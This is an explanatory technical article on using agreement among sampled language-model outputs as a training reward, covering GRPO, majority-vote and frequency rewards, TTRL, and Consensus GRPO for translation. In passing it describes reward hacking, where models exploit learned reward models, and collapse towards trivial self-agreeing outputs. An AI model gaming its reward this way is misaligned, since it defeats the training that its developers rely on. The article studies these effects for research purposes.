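# Using consensus among sampled model outputs as a reward signal

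## What is a consensus reward?

A consensus reward is a training score for a language model's output that depends only on how well the output agrees with other outputs for the same prompt. It requires no answer key, human rater or second model to grade the output. Interest in these rewards grew from 2025 on. By then, reinforcement learning had become a standard way to improve models' reasoning, but it depended on problems with known answers.

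### Rollouts and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different text each time. Thirty-two attempts at one geometry problem will differ in wording, in the order of the steps and sometimes in the final answer.

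In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, which is a probability distribution over complete outputs given a prompt. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy. A group is the set of rollouts for one prompt that a method scores against one another.

Each rollout then receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward rollouts more probable and low-reward rollouts less probable. It never gives the model a correct solution to copy, so the model will tend to learn any errors in the reward.

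The most trustworthy kind of reward is a gold reward, which comes from a known correct answer or a reliable external check. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model trained almost entirely with gold rewards. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known answer. For competition programming, a compiler ran the model's program against test cases. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

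Few other subjects offer checks like these. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that every new task needs its own answer, test or comparable criterion, and that these are expensive to produce in expert fields. Creative writing and open-ended questions are harder still, because several quite different responses may all be good. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) add in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that reliable labels become harder to get as models match or surpass the experts who would write them.

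The usual substitute is human preference. People compare outputs, and a second model learns to predict their choices. DeepSeek-AI trained a model this way to reward general helpfulness, using 66,000 preference pairs, though a model had judged the pairs instead of people. They used the preference-based reward only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because longer exposure could lead to reward hacking, where the measured reward goes up but the model does the task no better.

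### From rewards to advantages

Much of the work on consensus rewards uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older and widely used method, PPO, trains an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and takes the group's own average as the yardstick. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

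$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Every token in the rollout gets this same advantage. A positive value makes the rollout more likely in future and a negative value makes it less likely.

If 5 of 8 rollouts earn reward 1 and the other 3 earn reward 0, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), or about 0.484. Each successful rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.625) / 0.484, about +0.77, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.625) / 0.484, about −1.29. The eight advantages sum to zero because the mean is subtracted from each reward.

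(These figures use the standard deviation that divides by the number of rollouts, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it. Dividing by one less gives +0.72 and −1.21. *OR Else* (2026) lists the choice of convention among the things that affect the estimate.)

With rewards of 0 and 1, if a share $p$ of the group succeeds, each success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. When 7 of 8 rollouts succeed, the one failure gets −2.65 and each success gets +0.38. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts among GRPO's biases. When all 8 rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, the training signal from that prompt vanishes.

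Adding a constant to all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the advantages. So a reward only has to score the better rollouts in a group above the worse ones, with sensible gaps between them, which is easier than estimating the probability that each rollout is correct. This is a good part of why rough substitutes for a gold reward can work.

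GRPO's objective usually also includes a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, often the policy before training. A coefficient sets the penalty's strength. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04, *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001, and *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2026) used zero.

### Agreement in place of the answer key

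The advantage formula is the same wherever the rewards come from. Suppose we have no answer key for the problem above, and that five of eight rollouts end in the answer 42, two in 40 and one in 36. A majority-vote reward gives 1 to the five rollouts with the most common answer and 0 to the other three, so the advantages are again +0.77 and −1.29.

If 42 is correct, the update is exactly the one that a gold reward would have produced. If the correct answer is 40, the update makes five wrong rollouts more likely and pushes down the only two that were right. The vote pushes the rollouts towards one another whether or not they have settled on the right answer, as *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) observes. ("Majority" is a loose word here. The rule takes the most common answer even when it has less than half the votes, which is strictly a plurality, as Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) note in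 *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*.)

Most of this work relies on a hypothesis from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) about why the most common answer should be right. Correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer even when they differ, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) found that on the training questions of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, answers given by a larger share of samples were more often correct. But this is an empirical regularity that holds for some models on some questions. If a model has a firm misconception, its samples will all agree on the same wrong answer.

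Agreement among samples had other uses before it became a reward. The simplest is choosing which output to return. Self-consistency, the method of Wang and colleagues, samples several reasoning paths and returns the most common final answer. Translation researchers had long used a similar method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, which picks the candidate with the highest average similarity to the others. Neither method trains the model, and both need extra samples for every question.

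Huang and colleagues used agreement to pick training examples. They sampled 32 reasoning paths per question from a model with 540 billion parameters, kept the paths that reached the most common answer, and fine-tuned the model to reproduce them. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 74.4% to 82.1%, measured with self-consistency at test time both before and after fine-tuning. They excluded paths that reached other answers from the training set, so training didn't push the model away from those paths.

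A consensus reward in the strict sense scores every rollout during training, including those that disagree with the consensus. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang et al., 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, uses this reward to train on the unlabelled test questions themselves. This differs from picking examples in two ways. Rollouts that disagree with the consensus get negative advantages, so the model moves away from them. The group is also sampled from the current policy at each step, so earlier votes shape the model that produces later ones. Good early votes can therefore improve later ones, but early errors can also become entrenched.

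### Confidence rewards and judge rewards

Two other kinds of reward also do without an answer key, and it is easy to confuse them with consensus.

The nearer relative is a reward for confidence. He and colleagues divide the rewards that a model can supply for itself into certainty-based ones, which come from the token probabilities along a single rollout, and ensemble-based ones, which come from agreement across rollouts. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats majority voting as an ensemble-based signal. Some confidence rewards use entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and pay the model for keeping it low. Zhao and colleagues use self-certainty. At each position in a rollout $o$ it measures how far the next-token probabilities $p$ are from the uniform distribution $U$,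 in which every token is equally likely, and it then averages over the length of the rollout:

$$\text{self-certainty}(o) = \frac{1}{|o|} \sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \text{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t)$$

A rollout's consensus reward depends on the other rollouts in its group, but its self-certainty does not. If the other seven rollouts were replaced, the eighth's self-certainty would stay the same, while its consensus reward could change from 1 to 0. (Its advantage under self-certainty could still change, because the group's mean would.) In the example above, the model may have put nearly all the probability on one token at every step of the lone rollout that ended in 36. That rollout would then have very high self-certainty but a consensus reward of 0.

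Zhao and colleagues tried gold, consensus and confidence rewards side by side. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 7,500 competition mathematics problems with 7 rollouts per problem, changing only the reward:

| Reward in training | GSM8K (word problems) | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
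| Gold answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Self-certainty | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

On mathematics, the vote scored within a point of the gold reward, and self-certainty scored slightly below both. Only self-certainty improved performance on programming, which none of the three runs had trained on. These results come from one small model and one training set, so the exact gaps deserve little weight. Still, the vote's results were much closer to those of the gold reward than to those of self-certainty, the other label-free reward.

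Some methods resemble both consensus and confidence rewards. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) gives binary rewards by comparing a rollout's self-certainty with that of its peers. Like a vote, this compares rollouts across the group, but it compares their confidence rather than their answers. Two rollouts with contradictory answers could both be rewarded, so the method belongs with the confidence rewards.

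A judge reward comes from asking a model to assess the output. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) ask an evaluator model questions such as "Is the answer correct?" and use its probability of a positive judgment as the reward. A judge can approve a rollout that disagrees with all the others, which no consensus reward can do. If the judge is a stronger model than the policy, it also adds knowledge the policy lacks. That advantage disappears when the same model is both policy and judge, as in some of the systems that Yang and colleagues survey, but the judge still rates each output, whereas a consensus reward only compares outputs.

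Judges take time and can err. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Silence the Judge* that one pass through GSM8K with a 4-billion-parameter model took 1,412 minutes with GPT-4o as the judge and 651 minutes with a rule-based checker. They assumed that the judge handles two queries a second, so a faster service would narrow the gap. The risk of error is harder to reduce. *DeepSeek-R1* avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, on the ground that a model trained at large scale learns to exploit them.

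### Three ways to measure agreement

The simplest way to measure consensus is to count identical answers, and the majority-vote reward is the most basic version of this. Counting requires a program to extract the final answer from each rollout and a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. Both are available when the answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters. Many general tasks, as He and colleagues concede, have no suitable criterion for a vote. For example, eight good summaries of one article will be eight different texts, so each would get one vote.

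For such tasks one can average similarities instead. Ichihara and colleagues, who work on translation and summarisation, reward each rollout $y_i$ with its mean similarity to the group,

$$R_i = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{j=1}^{G} u(y_i, y_j)$$

where $u$ is a function that scores how alike two texts are. Theirs is BLEURT, a trained metric. This is the score from minimum Bayes risk decoding, moved from the time of use into training. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size, so 8 rollouts need up to 64 and 16 need up to 256.

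The remaining approach measures each rollout's distance to a centroid, the average of a set of vectors. Zhang and colleagues represent each rollout by its last hidden state, the internal vector the model computes at the final token. They estimate the group's centre in a way that gives outlying vectors little weight, then give higher rewards to rollouts closer to that centre. This method compares each rollout with only one point and uses vectors the model already computed during sampling.

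Rewards based on similarity or distance are continuous, so the outputs in a group rarely all get the same reward, which would leave the model nothing to learn from that prompt. However, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies small differences. If eight translations are about equally good and their average similarities range from 0.80 to 0.82, their advantages will still be of ordinary size, and the model will train on differences that may be mostly noise.

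## How does a majority vote become a reward?

Between 2022 and 2025, researchers used majority votes first to choose answers and training examples, then to build pairs of better and worse outputs, and finally to score every rollout in reinforcement learning.

### From choosing answers to training on them

The simplest way to get an answer from a language model is greedy decoding, in which the software takes the most probable token at every step. This gives one line of reasoning and one answer. But many lines of reasoning can end in the same answer, and the answer with the highest total probability may not be the one that greedy decoding reaches. Self-consistency therefore ignores how each of its $m$ outputs got to its answer, and returns

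$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $a_i$ is the final answer of output $i$ and $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. Wang and colleagues sampled 40 outputs per question from PaLM-540B, a large Google model. Accuracy on GSM8K was 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with the vote. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to that output, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1%, so plain counting lost nothing.

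That gain of 18 points required 40 outputs for every question. Huang and colleagues kept most of it without the extra sampling by fine-tuning the same model on the reasoning that led to its majority answers. Afterwards the model scored 73.5% with a single output per question, almost as high as the vote had scored before training. Its outputs also became less varied, so the best temperature for voting rose from 0.7 to 1.2. A higher temperature spreads probability more evenly over the possible tokens during sampling.

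Fine-tuning of this kind learns nothing from the answers that lose the vote. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, used those as well. They sampled eight outputs per question from Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, and at first kept the questions on which at least half of the outputs agreed. For each of these they paired an output that had the most common answer with one that had the least common answer. Training then raised the probability of the winner relative to the loser, using a method called direct preference optimization, with an extra term for imitating the winner. They weighted each pair by its vote margin,

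$$w = \frac{V^{+} - V^{-}}{k}$$

where $V^{+}$ and $V^{-}$ are the votes for the winner's and the loser's answers and $k$ is the number of outputs. Six votes against one gives a weight of 0.625, and four against two gives 0.25.

Two rounds of training raised accuracy on GSM8K with greedy decoding from 41.2% to 63.9%. Similar training with gold answers reached 64.3%, and the method of Huang and colleagues reached 56.7% on the same model. Weighting every pair equally still gave 62.6%, so most of the advantage over imitation probably came from the losing outputs rather than the weights.

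In both methods, all the votes for a round of training came from a fixed model, and there were only one or two rounds. The next step was to take a new vote at every update.

### The TTRL algorithm

TTRL, the method of Zuo and colleagues, handles each test question as follows:

1. Sample 64 rollouts from the current policy.
2. Extract the final answer from each rollout.
3. Take the most common answer as the pseudo-label, which stands in for the correct answer.
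4. Keep 32 of the 64 rollouts for training. Give each a reward of 1 if its answer equals the pseudo-label and 0 if it does not.
5. Compute the advantages and update the policy with GRPO.
6. On the next pass, sample new rollouts from the updated policy and vote again.

The vote uses more rollouts than the update because a larger sample gives a steadier pseudo-label, while training on only half of the rollouts saves computation. Other reinforcement learning algorithms can replace GRPO. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Zuo and colleagues got closely matching learning curves with PPO and with PRIME, which also scores intermediate steps.

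They trained a separate copy of the model for each test, making 10 passes (episodes) over the questions in MATH-500, 30 over 83 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and 80 over the 30 problems of AIME 2024. At 64 rollouts per question, the MATH-500 run alone needs 320,000 rollouts. In *Confidence Is All You Need*, Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025) criticise the amount of sampling this requires and propose a confidence-based objective that uses 16 samples per question.

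### Results on mathematics and science tests

The table gives average accuracy before and after TTRL. Average accuracy is the share of individual rollouts that were correct, with 16 rollouts per question. GPQA is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
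| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The best-known result is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9% to 40.2%, or from about four of the 30 problems to about twelve. Gains on GPQA were much smaller, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B got slightly worse on it.

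Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the correct answers, which is ordinarily cheating but shows how much the missing answers cost. TTRL's learning curve came close to that of this run. A model trained on one of the tests also improved on the others, so it had not merely memorised its own votes. (These runs were fairly short, and He and colleagues found that longer training on such rewards can undo the gains.)

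It is harder to say how much of this is better mathematics, particularly for the Qwen2.5 models. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model never did so on problems published after its release. It had evidently seen many of the test problems during its original training, so it could have recalled some answers instead of working them out.

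The starting scores are also doubtful. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven well-known reinforcement learning papers against official and standardised evaluations, and found that most understated how good the models were before training. One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards* (2025), reports gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 of 28.8 points with gold rewards, 26.5 with majority-vote rewards and 21.4 with random rewards. A random reward carries no information about which rollouts are right, so only about 5 points of the 26.5-point gain on this model and test can be credited to majority voting.

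Wu and colleagues trace much of the apparent gain to the prompt format. Qwen's base models score far worse when the question is put in the official chat template, and training mostly recovers that loss. TTRL's own results also point to this explanation. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of MATH-500's five levels but 36.3% on the middle one. Its outputs on the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. A model that lacked mathematical skill should do best on the easiest problems, so it seems more likely that the model often failed to stop and state an answer. After training on the easiest level, it scored 71.2% with outputs averaging 624 tokens.

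The Llama result is therefore less striking but better evidence that the vote helps. Wu and colleagues found little sign that Llama-3.1-8B had memorised these tests, and random rewards did little for the instruction-tuned version or harmed it. TTRL still raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 15 points. *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses TTRL as a baseline and reports smaller gains from it for instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models. The 7B version went from 70.4% to 77.6% on MATH-500 and from 10.2% to 13.3% on AIME 2024.

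### Scoring above the initial vote

Maj@64 is the share of problems on which the most common of 64 sampled answers is correct. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised it from 66.4% to 85.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. After training, a single rollout was correct 83.4% of the time on average, far more often than a vote of 64 rollouts from the original model.

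If training only taught the model to always give the answer that won the first vote, its average accuracy would rise from 46.7% to 66.4% and stop there. Voting again wouldn't help if learning on one question didn't affect the others, because a wrong answer that wins the first vote wins the next one more easily. To score above 66.4%, the model has to reach correct majorities on questions where its first majority was wrong, and it must have learned to do so from other questions.

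Wilson and colleagues draw this conclusion and support it with their own runs. On problems held out of training, where the model could not have been copying its votes, wrong majorities became correct about three times as often as fresh sampling alone would produce. However, the transfer between problems need not involve mathematical insight. A model that learns on one problem to stop and box its answer will do the same on the next, which would also raise accuracy above the initial vote.

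The original model's majority vote is a useful reference point for self-training, but even a method that votes only once can exceed it. Some of Huang and colleagues' results do so, although Zuo and colleagues call this initial vote the upper limit of such older methods. After fine-tuning, single outputs scored 93.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, compared with 90.0% for the original model's vote. On ANLI-A3, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, they scored 67.3%, compared with 63.4% for the vote. Huang and colleagues tested on questions outside the training set, so the model had not been trained on voted answers to them.

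A higher average can also hide losses on particular questions. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* tracked individual AMC problems while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct trained on its own majority votes. The model came to solve some problems that its first vote had got wrong, but it lost the correct answer to some that its first vote had got right. The paper attributes these losses to repeated reinforcement of wrong majority answers.

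### One group, two rewards

A majority-vote reward uses only the winner of the vote. A frequency reward uses the whole count, and gives each rollout the share of the group that reached its answer:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{j=1}^{G} \mathbb{1}(a_j = a_i)$$

He et al. list EMPO, a 2025 method, as an example. EMPO clusters outputs by meaning, and each output's reward is the relative size of its cluster.

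For example, four of eight rollouts in a group might end in 42, two in 41, one in 40 and one in 7. Under the majority-vote reward, the four that end in 42 earn 1 and the other four earn 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Under the frequency reward, each rollout earns the fraction of the group that shares its answer, which is 0.5 for 42, 0.25 for 41, and 0.125 for 40 and 7. Across the eight rollouts, these rewards have a mean of 0.344 and a standard deviation of 0.162.

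| Answer | Rollouts | Majority-vote reward | Advantage | Frequency reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 4 | 1 | +1.00 | 0.5 | +0.96 |
| 41 | 2 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.25 | −0.58 |
| 40 | 1 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.125 | −1.35 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.125 | −1.35 |

The two rewards treat 42 almost alike, but the frequency reward pushes the runner-up, 41, down less than the vote does, and pushes answers that appeared only once, such as 40, down more. It therefore does less harm than the vote if 41 is correct and more if 40 is correct.

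The mean frequency reward of 0.344 is the chance that two rollouts drawn at random from the group (allowing the same one twice) have the same answer. Raising it makes the model's answers more consistent, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when every rollout gives the same answer, correct or not. Li and colleagues likewise point out that, for voting in general, optimising for agreement concentrates probability on the answer that was already the most likely.

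When a group contains only two different answers, frequency and majority-vote rewards have the same effect unless the answers tie. A split of five to three gives frequency rewards of 0.625 and 0.375, which GRPO scales to +0.77 and −1.29, the same values it produces from majority-vote rewards of 1 and 0. In a four-four tie, every frequency reward is 0.5 and the group has no effect on training. A majority vote still has to pick one answer, and because TTRL's published pseudo-code has no rule for ties, Python's counting function picks the one that appeared first. If eight rollouts give eight different answers, they all get the same frequency reward, but the majority vote gives the first an advantage of +2.65 only because of its position in the list.

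### What a vote requires and what it loses

The result of a vote depends on how the program extracts and compares the answers. Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is", and more recent work usually takes the answer from inside a box. The program also needs to count equivalent answers as the same. If three rollouts end in 1/2, two in 0.5 and three in 2, then one half should win by five votes to three, but a program that compares only the characters would produce a tie between 1/2 and 2.

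The equality test also gives no credit for being close. In the worked example, the majority-vote reward scores 41 the same as 7. The frequency reward scores 41 higher, but only because it had more votes, and it scores 40 and 7 the same. For a number this may be reasonable, since an answer that is off by one may come from entirely mistaken reasoning. It matters more when the answer has many parts. Prasad and colleagues trained on logic puzzles whose solution is a table, and counted two outputs as agreeing only if the whole tables matched. Such matches were so rare that the researchers doubled the number of samples to 16 and, in the first round, accepted any answer with two votes. A table with one wrong cell counted for no more than a table of guesses. In the second round of training, the share of fully solved puzzles rose from 17.0% to 18.1% while the share of correct cells fell from 47.6%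 to 45.2%, as one might expect when only complete tables count.

A vote reward also does not reflect how many rollouts agree. Each rollout with the winning answer earns 1, whether three of eight gave that answer or seven of eight did. GRPO's scaling then gives each of these rollouts an advantage of +1.29 when three agree but only +0.38 when seven do, so each one is reinforced more strongly when the pseudo-label has less support. Switching to a frequency reward does not fix this, because GRPO rescales those rewards too.

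Prasad and colleagues did the opposite with their margin weights, and their experiments suggest that the margin is worth keeping. On GSM8K, the weights raised accuracy after the first round from 58.5% to 61.0%. Prasad and colleagues also varied the share of votes an answer needed before they would train on it. On MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes, raising this threshold from 10% to 50% cut the number of training pairs from 6,700 to 1,800 but increased accuracy from 15.4% to 17.4%. At a threshold of 70%, only about 700 pairs remained, and accuracy fell to 14.8%.

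A plain vote also ignores how sound the reasoning behind each answer looks. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) weight votes by the model's confidence at each step of the reasoning, and hold separate votes in subgroups so that training has more than one target. They report relative improvements of 13.1% on AIME 2025 and 8.1% on AMC. In 2022, weighting votes by the probability of the whole output made no difference to self-consistency, so the gain may come from the step-level weighting, the subgroups, or both.

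Unanimous groups, which give no training signal, become more common as training makes the model more consistent. Prasad and colleagues had to draw eight more samples at a temperature of 1.2 to find losing answers for their pairs. Bai and colleagues, whose method also trains on reworded versions of each question, use a question only if the majority's share is between 12.5% and 87.5%. Skipping unanimous groups saves computation and does no harm when the shared answer is right. When the shared answer is wrong, no reward based on agreement within that group can correct it, so any correction has to come from training on other questions.

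## How can agreement be scored when no two outputs match exactly?

Voting fails for translations, summaries and screen positions, where two boxes drawn around the same button usually differ by a few pixels. A similarity score can still reward such outputs for being close to one another.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Translation researchers were already scoring agreement this way in the early 2000s. In decision theory, the risk of a choice is the loss one should expect from it. Minimum Bayes risk decoding estimates the risk of each candidate output by comparing it with samples from the model, which stand in for the unknown correct output. Most recent work writes this in terms of a utility function $u(y, y')$, which is high when the two texts are similar. Given a set $\mathcal{H}$ of candidates and samples $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the method returns

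$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} u(y, y_j)$$

A translation scores well against nearly all the other samples if it makes the usual choices throughout, but a phrase that appears in none of them lowers its similarity to every one. The candidates are often the samples themselves, but *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to keep the two sets separate: the samples should represent everything the model might produce, good or bad, while the candidates only need to include good outputs.

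Bertsch and colleagues also show that self-consistency is a special case of this method. If $u$ is 1 when two outputs have the same final answer and 0 otherwise, an output's average utility is the share of samples that gave its answer, and the method returns the most common answer. That share is the frequency reward, so using average similarity as the reward extends the frequency reward to outputs that have no extractable answer.

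Minimum Bayes risk decoding needs fewer samples than the number of possible texts might suggest. In *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that under certain assumptions the method approaches the best possible choice at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. At that rate, quadrupling the samples halves the shortfall.

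The utility function defines what counts as agreement. BLEU, an older metric, counts the word sequences that two texts share. BLEURT and COMET are neural networks trained to predict human ratings. The metric's faults carry over to the outputs it is used to select. Bertsch and colleagues cite findings that using BLEU leads to shorter sentences, and that using COMET leads to more errors in names and numbers because it is not sensitive enough to such errors.

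A natural precaution is to choose outputs with one metric and evaluate them with another. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested this in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They sampled 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro across 14 language pairs. Choosing by BLEURT raised the BLEURT score from 77.3 with greedy decoding to 82.3, but raised COMET only from 85.2 to 85.5 and lowered BLEU from 26.4 to 21.0. Human raters then marked errors in the translations for six of the language pairs. Decoding with a single metric did no better than greedy decoding in this evaluation, even where scores on other neural metrics had improved, but choosing by average rank across several metrics did better.

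Scoring summaries by their agreement also leaves out the source article, so a false detail shared by most samples raises their scores. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization Using Minimum Bayes Risk*, added a check against the article. They evaluated the chosen summaries with FIZZ, an automatic metric of how well the article supports a summary. On CNN/DailyMail news stories, choosing by consensus alone raised the FIZZ score from 39.4, for ordinary sampled summaries, to 47.3. Making the check a quarter of the selection score raised it to 52.4, though that figure is probably inflated because the check used a metric that works much like FIZZ.

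### Consensus GRPO

Ichihara and colleagues' method, Consensus GRPO, uses a rollout's average utility against its group as the training reward. The aim is to train a model whose single output is as good as the one minimum Bayes risk decoding would pick from many. With 32 samples, decoding needs 32 generations and 1,024 comparisons for every input, while the trained model needs one generation and no comparisons.

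They also prove that the update points in a sensible direction. Let $\bar{u}(y \mid q)$ be the expected utility of output $y$ against an output drawn from the model for prompt $q$. The quantity that training should increase is the expected agreement

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)} \left[ \bar{u}(y \mid q) \right]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$. The theorem states that, for groups of two or more, the expected GRPO update $\hat{g}$ is a positive multiple of the gradient of $J$:

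$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{g}] = \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta), \qquad \alpha > 0$$

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The whole output counts as one action, and all outputs have the same length.
- The reward is the exact expected utility $\bar{u}$, not an average over a small group.
- $J$ is smooth and the update has bounded variance.
- The policy that generated the samples gives some probability to every output that the updated policy can produce.
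- The group's standard deviation, by which GRPO divides, has no systematic relation to the direction of the update.

The last assumption is doubtful, since the standard deviation comes from the same rollouts as the update. Ichihara and colleagues describe the assumption as mainly a technical convenience. They also tested Dr. GRPO, a variant that divides by neither the standard deviation nor the output length, and its version of the theorem does not need the assumption. Under a second theorem, the average squared size of the gradient after $T$ steps with learning rate $1/\sqrt{T}$ is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$. Training therefore approaches a point where small changes to the weights no longer increase agreement, though neither theorem addresses whether the outputs are good.

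The proof's last step also treats $\bar{u}$ as fixed while the policy changes, although in training the policy produces both the output and the texts it is compared with. If $u$ is symmetric, this only doubles the true gradient and the direction still holds. But it does change what the best policy is. Against a fixed set of comparison texts, the best output is the one that minimum Bayes risk decoding would choose. When the policy supplies both sides, any policy that always writes the same text agrees with itself perfectly, whatever the text. (Confidence rewards have a similar problem in open-ended writing, where Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, found a collapse towards trivial outputs.)

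Ichihara and colleagues trained two open instruction-tuned models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to translate English into Japanese, Chinese and German, using groups of 32 sampled outputs. They used BLEURT as the utility and COMET for evaluation. The table gives average COMET scores over the three languages.

| Method | Llama | Mistral | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.631 | 0.600 | 0.616 |
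| GRPO with random rewards | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.638 |
| Fine-tuning on outputs chosen by consensus | 0.766 | 0.577 | 0.672 |
| Minimum Bayes risk decoding, no training | 0.751 | 0.670 | 0.711 |
| GRPO with the model as its own judge | 0.706 | 0.721 | 0.714 |
| Consensus GRPO | 0.735 | 0.702 | 0.719 |
| Consensus Dr. GRPO | 0.754 | 0.741 | 0.748 |
| GRPO with human reference translations | 0.801 | 0.773 | 0.787 |

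Both consensus variants scored far above random rewards overall, so most of the gain comes from the content of the reward. The Dr. GRPO variant closed about three quarters of the gap between the untrained models and training with human references. Plain Consensus GRPO is less convincing, because it beat decoding by only 0.008 on average and in only three of the six combinations of model and language. For Llama translating into Chinese, it scored 0.723, compared with 0.773 for decoding and 0.720 for random rewards. The simplest method was fine-tuning on the chosen outputs, which needs no reinforcement learning. It scored highest of all the methods without references on Llama, but made Mistral worse than before training.

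These differences are hard to judge without human ratings. The separate evaluation metric was meant to show that the gains weren't specific to BLEURT, but Kovacs and colleagues found that one neural metric also overrates outputs chosen with another. Such bias is unlikely to explain all of the large gains over random rewards, but it could easily explain the 0.008 difference.

The judge reward came close to Consensus GRPO's score, but it depended heavily on the wording of the judge's instructions. With a different published prompt, its average fell below 0.47. Consensus GRPO uses no judge prompt, but it depends on the choice of metric.

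On XSum, a collection of news articles with one-sentence summaries, Ichihara and colleagues trained on 5,000 articles with groups of 16 and tested on 500. They scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words, not necessarily adjacent, that a summary shares with the human-written one. Consensus GRPO raised Llama's score from 0.362 to 0.410 and the Dr. GRPO variant raised it to 0.416, while decoding reached 0.365. For Mistral, Consensus GRPO raised the score from 0.231 to 0.247, the same as decoding, and the Dr. GRPO variant barely raised it (0.232). These scores are averages over three runs.

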